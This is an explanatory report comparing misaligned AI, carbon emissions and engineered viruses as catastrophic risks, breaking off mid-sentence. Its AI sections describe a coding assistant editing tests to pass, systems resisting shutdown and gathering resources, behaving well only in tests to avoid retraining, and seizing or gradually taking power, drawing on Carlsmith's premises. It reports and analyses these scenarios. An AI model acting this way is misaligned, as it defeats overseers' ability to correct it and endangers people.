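# Misaligned AI, carbon emissions and engineered viruses compared as global catastrophic threats

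## The three threats and what counts as a catastrophe

Researchers who study global catastrophes often list misaligned AI, carbon emissions and engineered viruses together. The three have little in common physically, since one is software, one is a waste gas, and one is genetic material in a protein coat. Researchers compare them because people have created or could create each one, and because serious writers have argued that each could cause worldwide harm.

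A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. This happens because developers train modern systems instead of writing their goals line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system's outputs score well on some measure, and a system can learn to score well without learning what its makers wanted. In a small case, a coding assistant asked to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests instead. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of research on human extinction, quotes an extreme case that the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined in 2002, in which people ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the matter of the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The main fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

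Malicious use is deliberate harm that people do with a technology. When the technology is AI, the system may work exactly as its user wishes. A fraudster who has a chatbot write scam letters has no alignment problem, and if anything, a more obedient chatbot would make the fraud easier. Some cases involve both malicious use and misalignment, as when somebody deliberately gives a capable system a destructive goal and then cannot stop it.

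Global warming is an unintended by-product of burning coal, oil and gas for energy, which adds carbon dioxide to the air. Sunlight warms the land and sea, which give off the energy as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs part of that radiation and sends some of it back down. As the amount of carbon dioxide rises, the Earth loses less heat to space than it takes in from the sun, until the surface has warmed enough to restore the balance. Much of the gas stays in the air for centuries, so the warming depends mainly on the total that people have ever emitted. Climate scientists call the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide the climate sensitivity. They also look for tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, changes in a way that sustains itself.

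Natural viruses change through copying errors and exchanges of genetic material, and the variants that spread best become common. An engineered virus is one whose genome somebody has deliberately altered or built in a laboratory. Much of this work is useful, and some vaccines and gene therapies use disabled viruses. The fear is that someone will make a virus with a combination of properties that evolution has not produced, such as very easy spread and a very high death rate. Natural selection favours spread whether or not the victims die, but a person could try to make a virus both contagious and deadly. Much of the debate is about gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, in this case mainly transmissibility or virulence. An engineered virus could escape by accident or be released deliberately. Laboratories can also leak natural viruses, so tracing an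 outbreak to a laboratory would not settle whether anyone had altered the virus.

### Definitions and thresholds

A global catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of an event that seriously damages human welfare worldwide, though definitions vary in detail. In *The Era of Global Risk*, Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023) give three characteristics, any one of which is enough: a sudden and widespread disaster that governments and companies together cannot control; significant harm at the global scale, such as a large and sudden fall in population; or the failure of critical global systems. The first two mention suddenness, so a fast pandemic fits them easily. Warming builds up over decades and fits most naturally under the third, through the failure of systems such as food supply.

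Existential risk is a narrower idea. Bostrom's 2002 definition, which Beard and Torres call perhaps the most canonical to date, covers outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A collapse from which civilisation never recovers would therefore count, even if humans survived. Beard, Rees and their co-editors suggest distinguishing extinction risk from existential risk, because the latter depends on what one considers a desirable future. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the United States Congress defined existential risk as only the potential for human extinction.

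Whether climate change counts as a catastrophe depends heavily on the threshold. The research organisation RAND carried out the federal assessment of six dangers ordered by the 2022 act, and the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. summarised its climate findings in *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024). According to his summary, the assessors noted that there is no accepted definition of a global health catastrophe from climate change, and they borrowed one from an earlier report: the death of 25% of the population, or 2 billion people out of 8 billion. That is about ten times the toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic. They found no published study suggesting a single event of that size, and no indirect mechanism, such as a collapse of global food supplies, that would produce it. Even the total deaths over a century fell below the threshold. Pielke concludes that climate change is important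 but not an existential risk.

The conclusion about extinction may well be right, but the 25% threshold is a choice. The act gives no number and refers only to events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale, and the assessors themselves called 25% a very high bar. Some studies use 10% of humanity instead, which is about 800 million people today. Under that threshold, a climate disaster could qualify with less than half as many deaths, though it would still have to be several times worse than the 1918 pandemic, which killed a few percent of the people then alive.

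Harm can also be measured in healthy years lost. The usual unit is the DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Warming counts as a large harm on this measure even if it never kills a tenth of humanity, because heat, hunger and infection add to the total year after year. Ordinary diseases also count as large harms. A threat that has not yet made many people ill, such as misaligned AI, can be included only by multiplying an assumed loss by a guessed probability. Under Bostrom's definition, a misaligned AI system that took permanent control of the world without killing anyone could be an existential catastrophe, even though the death toll would be zero.

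### How the three came to be listed together

Writers imagined two of these dangers long before scientists took them up. Beard and Torres trace the idea of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines to an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler, and describe a 1923 novel in which an engineered bacterium destroys the food supply. After the Second World War, scientists began to issue warnings too, usually about one hazard at a time. Physicists warned of nuclear war, Rachel Carson warned of pesticides in *Silent Spring*, and in 1972 the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, economists and officials, published a computer model of the limits to economic growth.

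Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, covered many of these dangers in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*. They included biological weapons, artificial intelligence and more exotic possibilities such as accidents in high-energy physics. He put the chance that civilisation survives the next hundred years at about 50%. Beard and Torres think this figure has little scientific value, but they grant that it drew public and scholarly attention. A year later, the American judge Richard Posner published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, which argued on cost-benefit grounds that events that could cause global ruin, including global warming and bioterrorism, deserve special attention.

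The next landmark was *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a volume of essays by 26 academics that Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. They arranged it by cause, with separate parts for risks from nature, unintended consequences (including climate change and AI) and hostile acts (including biotechnology). An engineered virus that escapes by accident doesn't fit this scheme well, and neither does an AI system that somebody misuses. Beard and Torres raise a deeper problem with sorting risks by cause. It encourages researchers to trace each path from trigger to disaster and then block it, which works only if the paths are few and simple enough to model.

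Later lists also include all three threats. The Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks with infinite impact* names extreme climate change, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence alongside nuclear war and asteroid impacts, and its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2023) has chapters on biological warfare, pandemics, AI and climate catastrophe. Congress included all three among the six dangers in its 2022 act, with synthetic biology as one possible source of a severe pandemic.

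The closest match to the three threats compared here is in *Facing disaster* (Torres, 2018), a survey by Phil Torres, who now publishes as Émile P. Torres and co-wrote the history above. Torres argued that three "Great Challenges" deserve immediate attention: environmental degradation, the spread of unprecedented destructive power through dual-use technologies (those that serve both good and harmful ends), and misaligned algorithms that exceed human intelligence in every cognitive domain. The first two are broader than the threats in this report, since environmental degradation includes biodiversity loss as well as climate change, and engineered viruses are only one product of dual-use technology. The third is narrower than misaligned AI in general, because a system could pursue the wrong goal and do great damage while remaining worse than people at many things. Torres argued that each challenge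 alone could cause "a significant loss of expected value in the future", a standard closer to Bostrom's than to any count of deaths.

### The 2023 statement on AI and extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to Roose's New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement does not distinguish between natural and engineered pandemics,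 and it does not mention climate change.

The omission of climate change is more noticeable because the signatories included climate scientists. The organisers explained that the text was short because the signatories did not all agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said he had not wanted to push a long list of interventions. These reasons explain the lack of policies better than the omission of climate change. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* introduced the statement without explaining the omission, although its next item likened competition between AI developers to the failure to cut carbon emissions.

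Under the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Statement on AI Extinction*, one reader wanted climate change included in the sentence, arguing that the world already handles it comparatively well, so promising AI the same attention as pandemics and nuclear war is not promising much. Another replied that AI is more like biological and nuclear risks, since fewer actors are involved and the disaster would in many scenarios be abrupt. Two more gave tactical reasons for leaving climate change out, saying that the comparison could provoke both American political camps and that many potential signatories would refuse to rank AI with climate change. These are outsiders' guesses about a choice the organisers never explained, though the point about abruptness is substantive. On the Alignment Forum's copy of the same announcement, a commenter objected to the comparison with nuclear war on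 the grounds that nuclear war cannot cause extinction.

The statement did not mention climate change, but some of its critics did. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, Sasha Luccioni, climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face, called it misleading to put existential AI risk on a level with climate change and pandemics, which she said were already harming millions of people, while the AI risk was "very hypothetical". Her objection holds for pandemics even without the comparison to climate change. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* lists AI's resource consumption and its effect on the climate among the present harms that other critics wanted addressed.

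Many ordinary readers reacted as Luccioni did. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a survey in which 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The researchers then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems mattered more, and climate change came up particularly often. Some of them may have rejected only the comparison, thinking AI less urgent than nuclear war but still wanting governments to act on it. The question did not separate these two issues.

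### Kinds of evidence

Luccioni's complaint is mainly about evidence, since people can measure the damage from warming and pandemics, while the case for an AI catastrophe rests more on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. Six kinds of evidence bear on the three threats. A causal argument sets out the steps from a first cause to a global disaster, and can show that the disaster is possible if every step holds. Observation can show that a harm, or an early stage of one, has already occurred, but it cannot confirm human extinction because no one would survive to report it. A controlled experiment can show that a factor produces a particular effect under known conditions. Models and scenario studies can show what follows from stated assumptions, including the tail risk, which is the chance of an outcome far worse than the central estimate. Expert forecasts, such as the philosopher Toby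 Ord's estimates of existential risk, show what informed people believe, and they carry more weight when the forecasters have a measured record of accuracy on similar questions. A comparative assessment can rank several threats by a chosen measure of harm.

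## The causal arguments, from first cause to global catastrophe

A causal argument for a global catastrophe links something people do, or could soon do, to a worldwide disaster. The early steps of the climate argument are settled physics, and the doubt comes near the end. In the virus argument, the arithmetic of an epidemic is simple, but it is uncertain what viruses someone could make and how well people would respond. The AI argument has open questions at nearly every step, which is why one well-known version assigns a probability to each.

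### Carbon emissions

The argument from emissions to catastrophe has five steps:

1. People burn fossil fuels and clear forests, which adds carbon dioxide to the air.
2. The planet warms roughly in proportion to the total that people have emitted.
3. The warming cuts harvests, makes some regions dangerously hot, and worsens extreme weather and some diseases.
4. Several countries or supply systems fail at about the same time, and each failure makes others more likely.
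5. The failures kill a large part of humanity, or leave societies too weak to recover from some other disaster.

Warming is nearly proportional to total carbon dioxide emissions because two effects roughly cancel. Carbon dioxide already blocks most of the infrared radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs best, so each extra tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the one before. But oceans and forests take up a smaller share of emissions as the total grows, so more of each later tonne stays in the air. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, graphs warming since the late nineteenth century against total emissions in *Figure SPM.10*, and the result is a nearly straight line.

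The slope of that line allows a simple calculation. Open Risk Manual's *Transient Climate Response to Cumulative CO2 Emissions* gives the IPCC's best estimate as 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. In IPCC usage, "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. For a year's emissions, ZDFheute's *"Global Carbon Project": Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026) reports a projection of 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, from an international team of more than 140 researchers. The warming added by that year is then

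43.3 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.02°C,

or between 0.012°C and 0.027°C over the likely range. Nobody could feel a change that small, and natural variation often moves the global average by more from one year to the next. But the additions accumulate. Fifty years at the 2026 rate would add about 1°C, with a range of roughly 0.6°C to 1.4°C.

By the same arithmetic, lower emissions do not cool the planet. Warming from carbon dioxide stops only when people add no more to the air than they remove. The researchers expect emissions from fossil fuels to fall by 0.4% in 2026, partly because the war in Iran cut oil use, but fires in drained peatlands and damaged forests in equatorial Asia have pushed total emissions up. Even if total emissions had fallen by 0.4%, they would still have added almost 0.02°C of warming that year.

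The relationship might also stop being linear. Thawing permafrost and burning forests release carbon, and Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Climate Endgame* that such feedbacks may have tipping points instead of growing in step with warming. They add that climate models often omit them.

*Climate Endgame* is mainly a call for research, but it contains one of the more explicit accounts of how warming could lead to a global catastrophe. The authors expect four main causes of mass death: famine and undernutrition, extreme weather, conflict, and diseases that insects and other animals carry. For famine, they cite a study of the four largest maize-producing regions, which put the yearly chance of a production loss above 10% at 7% with 2°C of warming and 86% with 4°C. Harvest failures in several of these regions at once would raise food prices everywhere, and the poorest importing countries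 would suffer first.

Their argument that warming could lead to conflict depends on where extreme heat occurs. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and along the Gulf coast. Under a scenario with fairly high emissions and population growth, that number would reach about 2 billion by 2070. Many of these people would live in countries with weak governments, and some of those countries have nuclear weapons or laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. They grant that the relation between climate and conflict is complicated, and that warming may be a risk factor mainly where ethnic conflict already exists.

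Kemp and colleagues then argue that the separate harms could combine. They compare this to the financial crisis of 2007–2008, in which losses in one market spread through interdependent banks and countries. A food shock could lead governments to ban exports, the bans could deepen shortages abroad, and the shortages could bring down governments that were already weak. Finally, warming could make it harder to recover from other disasters. A society that could rebuild after a nuclear war in a stable climate might fail if warming were also shrinking its harvests. Kemp and colleagues call this a latent risk, because it does no damage until some other disaster occurs.

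The most doubtful step is the one from regional damage to worldwide failure. People have already adapted on a large scale. Average cereal yields have roughly tripled since the early 1960s, while the world warmed by about 1°C. Farmers can change crops and planting dates, and much of the world's maize feeds animals or makes fuel, so governments could in principle divert it to people. A 10% loss of maize would cause a serious price shock, but it would fall far short of killing a tenth of humanity. Modern famines have also come more from poverty, war and bad government than from a worldwide lack of food. That makes a global famine less likely, though people in the most vulnerable countries would still be in danger.

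Adaptation is limited because it costs money that poor countries lack and works best when other countries are stable enough to trade and lend. This is why Kemp and colleagues emphasize failures that happen together. They also accept that modern food and transport networks can absorb shocks that ruined earlier societies, and that historians should be careful about drawing lessons from ancient collapses. Their maize figures and population maps show that the pressures could become severe, but not that governments would respond badly enough to let them cause a worldwide collapse. As the previous section noted, RAND's assessors found no published mechanism that would produce deaths on the scale they were looking for.

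Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that researchers should study such outcomes but deny that anyone has neglected them. They say the IPCC already overemphasizes catastrophic scenarios, including an extreme emissions pathway known as RCP8.5. Kemp and colleagues had cited text searches which found that IPCC reports mention warming of 3°C or more too rarely, given how likely it is. The exchange is mostly about emphasis, and both sides could be right, since a report can rely heavily on one extreme pathway and still say little about how societies would cope with the result. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Burgess et al*, whose full title calls the risks "neglected, plausible, and safe to study", a weaker claim than calling them likely.

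In some popular accounts, warming causes extinction more directly, by turning the Earth into another Venus. In this runaway greenhouse, warming evaporates water and the vapour traps more heat, until the oceans have boiled away. A warmer surface normally restores the balance by giving off more heat, but a very hot and humid atmosphere can release only a limited amount. Physicists calculate this limit at a little under 300 watts per square metre, and the oceans would boil away only if the Earth absorbed more sunlight than that. It absorbs about 240. Carbon dioxide makes it harder for heat to leave but has little effect on the amount of sunlight coming in, so burning the remaining fossil fuels should not push the planet over the limit. The sun is slowly growing brighter and will probably do so in something like a billion years.

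The geological record supports this. Kemp and colleagues note that the worst IPCC scenarios would return temperatures by the next century to levels last seen in the Early Eocene, around 50 million years ago. They rightly present this as a warning about the speed of the change, but it's also good evidence that the Earth can be that warm without losing its oceans.

Warming could still be very large without a runaway greenhouse effect. Kemp and colleagues cite simulations in which a type of low cloud that reflects sunlight suddenly breaks up at high carbon dioxide levels, adding about 8°C. The planet would settle at a new temperature instead of heating without limit, but an extra 8°C on top of earlier warming would make adaptation far harder than in any case discussed above. Kemp and colleagues call such effects largely speculative. A causal argument can show only that extreme warming has not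 been ruled out, and estimating its probability requires climate models.

### Engineered viruses

The virus argument is also short enough to set out in five steps:

1. Somebody makes a virus that spreads easily and kills a large share of the people who catch it.
2. The virus gets out, through an accident or because somebody releases it.
3. Each infected person infects more than one other, and the virus reaches many countries before anyone contains it.
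4. Vaccines, treatment and isolation come too late or protect too few people.
5. The disease kills a large part of humanity, either directly or by causing essential services to break down.

Epidemiologists measure spread with the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If R0 is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out, but if it is above 1, the outbreak grows. With an R0 of 3, one case leads to three, then nine, then 27, until the virus starts to run out of people to infect.

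A simple equation gives the share of a population, z, that catches the virus by the end:

z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

The equation follows if people mix at random and nobody changes their behaviour. Over the whole epidemic, a share z of the population catches the virus, and each infected person has infectious contact with R0 others on average, including people who have already had it. Each person in the population therefore receives R0·z infectious contacts on average. Because contacts happen at random, the chance of receiving none is exp(−R0·z). People who receive none escape infection, and their share of the population is 1 − z, so 1 − z = exp(−R0·z).

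Since z appears on both sides, one solves the equation by trying values until the sides match. For an R0 of 3, the answer is about 0.94, so the virus infects 94% of the population if nobody responds. If it kills 10% of those it infects, 9.4% of humanity dies, or about 750 million people out of 8 billion. This is just short of the 10% threshold that some studies use for a global catastrophe. The results for other reproduction numbers follow.

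| R0 | Share infected | People who escape, out of 8 billion | Deaths at 10% fatality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 3.3 billion | 5.8% of humanity |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 billion | 8.0% |
| 3 | 94% | 480 million | 9.4% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 20 million | 10.0% |

The least realistic feature of the worked example is that nobody responds to the epidemic. People who hear that a disease is killing one patient in ten stay at home if they can, even when no government tells them to. If this cut the reproduction number from 3 to 1.5 for the whole epidemic, the share of people infected would fall from 94% to 58%, and about 290 million fewer people would die. A stronger response could bring the reproduction number below 1 and end the epidemic early.

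With an R0 of 3, an epidemic starts to shrink once two-thirds of people are immune, because each infected person then infects only one other on average. Infections continue beyond two-thirds because so many people are already ill at that point. A slower epidemic produces fewer of these late infections and gives researchers time to make vaccines. However, the calculation includes only deaths from the disease itself. If nurses, drivers and power-station workers fell ill together or refused to come to work, the fatality rate could rise well above 10%.

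The most common objection is that no virus could be both very contagious and very deadly. The AI researcher Toby Walsh makes it in a 2026 article that ACS, the Australian Computer Society, republished. He calls it a rule of biology that viruses that spread easily are typically less fatal, since a virus that kills quickly leaves its victims little time to infect others. Covid-19 spread everywhere and killed less than 1% of humanity. The Black Death killed more than a third of Europe's people, but Walsh expects that modern medicine and sanitation would make plague much less deadly today. (Plague is a bacterial disease, which antibiotics can treat, so it is only a rough guide to viruses.)

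There is some good evidence that deadlier viruses spread less, but this is a tendency with serious exceptions. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and at first it killed nearly every rabbit it infected. Within a few years somewhat milder strains had become dominant because their hosts lived longer and passed them on more often, but these strains were still very deadly. Smallpox killed about 30% of its victims and circulated among people for many centuries. Killing the host reduces a virus's spread only to the extent that it cuts transmission short, which varies greatly between diseases.

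Deliberate design might weaken the tendency further. The trade-off comes from natural selection over many rounds of infection, so it explains which strains last much better than it explains what a virus could do in its first year. A person who wanted to cause harm would not need a virus that lasted for centuries, and a careless researcher might combine properties that natural selection would have kept apart. After a release, selection would act on the new virus as it did on myxoma, and milder strains might eventually take over, but many people could die first.

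The argument shows only that a high fatality rate and easy spread do not logically exclude each other, not that a virus with both would be easy to build. How far people can control these properties has to be determined by experiment. A change that strengthens one property often damages another, for reasons of basic biology that apply to human designers as much as to evolution. Laboratory work also cannot confirm how a virus will spread through a human population.

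Extinction is much harder to cause than mass death. In the worked example, 6% of humanity never catches the virus, even though nobody takes precautions. A virus with an R0 of 3 that killed everyone it infected would therefore leave about 480 million people alive. Real populations also do not mix at random, and some people live on remote islands or can cut themselves off. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa closed the islands to ships, and nobody there died of the disease. In nearby Western Samoa, which let an infected ship dock, about a fifth of the population died.

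Each further measure also makes the last survivors harder to infect. As people die, recover or hide, an infected person meets fewer people who can catch the disease, and those who remain have the most time to prepare and the strongest reasons to stay apart. To cause extinction directly, a virus would have to get past isolation, natural resistance, vaccines and treatment everywhere. To cause a global catastrophe, it would have to get past them only in enough large countries. The survivors might still go hungry and lose the skills they need to rebuild, so a pandemic could threaten humanity's long-term future without killing everyone.

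### Misaligned AI

AI Impacts, a research group, describes what it considers the most discussed extinction scenario, in which AI systems with their own goals take control of the future. With the intermediate steps filled in, the argument is this:

1. Developers build AI systems that make plans in pursuit of goals and outperform people at work that brings power.
2. Training gives some of these systems goals that their developers did not intend.
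3. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so the systems try to get them.
4. People fail to notice this, or fail to stop it in time.
5. The systems gain so much control that people can never take it back.

The step from having a wrong goal to seeking power is called instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will often find the same intermediate goals useful. For example, an AI system whose only goal is to cut delivery times for a shipping company cannot do so after somebody switches it off. More computers would let it plan better routes, and more money would buy more lorries. If it is good enough at planning, it may work out that avoiding shutdown and gaining resources both serve its goal. The same reasoning would apply to a system meant to prove theorems or sell insurance, and it does not assume that the system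 hates people or has an instinct for self-preservation.

However, a system that cares only about finishing its task in the next ten minutes gains little from spending a long time acquiring resources, and one that expects its operators to catch it may do better by obeying. A system can also be very useful without making long-term plans. Instrumental convergence is therefore a claim about capable planners with long-term goals, and it doesn't establish how many AI systems will fit that description.

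*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, breaks the argument into six premises. Carlsmith estimated the probability that each would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true. The systems he considered outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy. They also make plans and understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans.

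| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Multiplied so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
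| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls the numbers subjective and unstable, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The table is most useful for locating where people disagree. For example, someone who is sure that people will build such systems and have strong reasons to do so, but otherwise agrees with Carlsmith, gets about 10%. Halving the probability that the alignment problem is that hard halves his total.

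Two premises have the lowest probability, 40%. One concerns the difficulty of alignment, and it requires more than alignment being hard. Few companies would want to release a system that openly grabbed resources in testing, so the dangerous case is a system that looks good enough to release but would seek power in use. Carlsmith thinks training can probably remove a lot of visible power-seeking, and that ordinary testing would catch many problems. But developers do not directly control a system's goals, so good behaviour in training can have more than one explanation.

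A system might also behave well during tests because it predicts that bad behaviour would lead its developers to retrain it. Carlsmith considers this possible but fairly specific, since the system would have to care about what happens after the test and its deception would have to go unnoticed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps his premises onto claims that researchers can check, lists situational awareness as a precondition, meaning that the system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. This makes that part of the argument testable, because a system that cannot tell a test from ordinary use cannot reliably behave well only in tests.

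Carlsmith also put the chance that severe damage would lead to a permanent loss of human power at 40%. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. By one estimate he cites, Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, and people still remained in power. Damage on that scale would alarm governments, and Carlsmith expects they would often respond with recalls, new laws and international agreements. Nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and scientists have largely refrained from human cloning although some people would pay for it. He lists several ways correction could still fail. AI capabilities might rise too fast for anyone to learn from the early failures. Companies that skipped expensive safety measures might outcompete the careful ones, with the rest of the world bearing most of the risk. Some systems might also behave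 well for years, until they had a good chance of seizing power.

Carlsmith gives the last premise, that losing power would be an existential catastrophe, a probability of 95%, but admits that he spent little time on it. He doubts that a very intelligent machine would work out what is right and build a good future without us, because intelligence does not seem to change goals in this way. For example, a program built to lose at chess gets better at losing as it grows more capable. He wants people to choose whether to share power with AI systems. He thinks they may eventually do so, and he does not claim that humans have a permanent right to rule.

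#### Intelligence and power

In his ACS article, Walsh disputes an earlier step in the chain. He considers another version of Bostrom's story about the calculating device, in which the machine makes paperclips, and replies that the story wrongly equates intelligence with power. He argues that the machine would need planning permission to cover the planet with factories. Interest groups would go to court and environmental activists would block the bulldozers, much as people are already resisting new data centres.

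Walsh is right that intelligence alone does not bring control, since many intelligent people have very little of it. Carlsmith makes a similar point at length. Making computer chips requires expensive factories, experiments take time, and banks and governments watch for fraud. A system that outperforms any single person may still lose to a large organisation, especially one with well-behaved AI systems of its own. He also qualifies the popular analogy that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, noting that chimpanzees have never controlled the fate of mice despite being more intelligent than them.

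But Walsh's obstacles work only when people can see what is happening and want to stop it. A computer program can be copied secretly, without planning permission. Carlsmith lists many routes to power, including hacking, investing, paying people for work and influencing politics, and several of them are legal. A system could also gain considerable influence by selling things that people want. Demand has had a similar effect with data centres: some communities have blocked projects, but companies have gone on building elsewhere because customers pay for the service. Walsh's obstacles make a sudden takeover less likely and give people time to react, but they are less effective against a system that people find useful and come to depend on.

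A RAND researcher described in Scientific American how his team studied whether a powerful AI system could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would have a motive to do so. The causal argument does not require extinction, because a permanent loss of control already counts as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

#### Long chains of premises

Another objection is that the argument needs too many things to go wrong. Six premises at 80% each give a combined probability of only 26%, and most people would put several of these premises below 80%. A story about the future that needs every premise to hold is usually less likely than it sounds. Carlsmith shares some of this worry, saying that his scenario feels like "a very specific way things could go" and that visions of the future of this type are generally wrong.

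He also warns that the method can produce numbers that are too low. If somebody splits each of the six premises in two and again assigns 80% to each, out of a general reluctance to sound certain, the total falls from 26% to 7%, although nothing about the world has changed. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, a reader would probably be much more worried about the next step than they are now. The conclusion could also be true even if one of the premises is false, for example if somebody built a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Given his own estimates for the premises, Carlsmith therefore treats their product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

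Using fewer premises doesn't fully solve the problem, because a single forecast of "AI catastrophe by 2070" depends on the same events without listing them. The objection also applies to the other threats. For an engineered virus to cause a catastrophe, somebody must make it, it must be released and spread worldwide, and the response must fail. The climate argument has just as many steps, but people have already observed the early ones, so much less uncertainty remains to be multiplied. The number of premises matters less than how uncertain each one is once the earlier ones have come true. By that standard the AI argument is the most uncertain of the three, which is a reason to distrust any exact figure, including a very low one.

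#### A gradual loss of influence

All of this concerns AI systems that seek power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that humanity could lose control without any system trying to take it:

1. AI systems become cheaper or better than people at more and more kinds of work and decisions.
2. Companies, governments and other institutions replace people in order to keep up with their competitors.
3. The institutions depend less on people, so they have less reason to serve them.
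4. People lose the jobs, money and political influence that they would need to reverse the change.

The important step in the paper's argument is about institutions' dependence on people. Governments have usually needed people to pay taxes, work in offices and serve in armies, and companies have needed workers and customers. This gives ordinary people some influence even where their formal rights are weak, since they can strike, emigrate or refuse to fight. The paper argues that this participation keeps institutions roughly in line with human interests, and that AI could remove it without anyone planning to. A state that drew most of its income from automated companies and ran its police with machines would have less to fear from unhappy citizens. The paper says this could happen without any single breakthrough in AI.

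This version avoids some of the objections to the takeover scenario. It requires no deception, and Walsh's protesters would have to oppose changes that are convenient and profitable at each stage. It also fits badly with the usual idea of misaligned AI, because every system might do what its owner asked. The harm resembles an externality such as carbon emissions, where the damage falls on people other than those who cause it. A company that replaces its staff with AI saves money, but the loss of human influence affects everyone.

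Walsh ranks a slow breakdown as the most probable of the five scenarios he discusses. In it, AI destroys jobs, spreads misinformation, divides politics and replaces human relationships with artificial ones, until society can no longer support human life. People do most of the damage to one another, and AI speeds it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a different outcome, in which institutions may keep working very well but no longer serve people.

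The gradual argument also has weak steps. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while human influence declines. This is questionable, since AI development depends on chip factories, electricity, investors and reasonable political stability, all of which mass unemployment or a constitutional crisis could disrupt. People also still vote and own property during the early stages, and they could use that influence to slow the change or share out the income from it.

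It is also hard to show that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human influence on a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful say, to 1, where their influence is strong. A low score is bad, but people have recovered from dictatorship and foreign rule before. The paper counts disempowerment as an existential catastrophe only when people have also permanently lost any realistic means of restoring their influence. It notes that dependence on AI need not lead to this, just as people depend on the electricity grid without being ruled by it. But AI, unlike the grid, makes decisions, and people could lose the ability to reverse a change some time before anyone noticed.

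## What has been observed so far

Carbon emissions have already begun to warm the planet, and scientists have measured the warming for decades. By contrast, nobody has shown that an engineered virus caused a pandemic, and no AI system has taken lasting control of a government or an economy. The record for viruses and AI is mainly accidents and failed attempts, which are harder to interpret than a rising temperature.

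### Emissions, temperature and heat deaths

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) divides this year's projected 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide into 38.2 billion from fossil sources and 5.1 billion from changes in land use, such as deforestation. The total for 2025 was 42.8 billion. The projected 0.4% fall in fossil emissions may not be real, since the estimates range from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, according to Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026). Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year in the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before, so they have nearly stopped growing but remain very high.

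The amount of carbon dioxide in the air has not levelled off. CBS News' *Greenhouse gas levels set records in 2025, U.N. says, expressing alarm* gives the figures of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency. The average concentration reached 426.8 parts per million in 2025, which is 53% above the level before 1750. It rose by 2.8 parts per million during the year, while in the 1960s it rose by about 0.8 a year. One part per million of the atmosphere amounts to about 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the air gained

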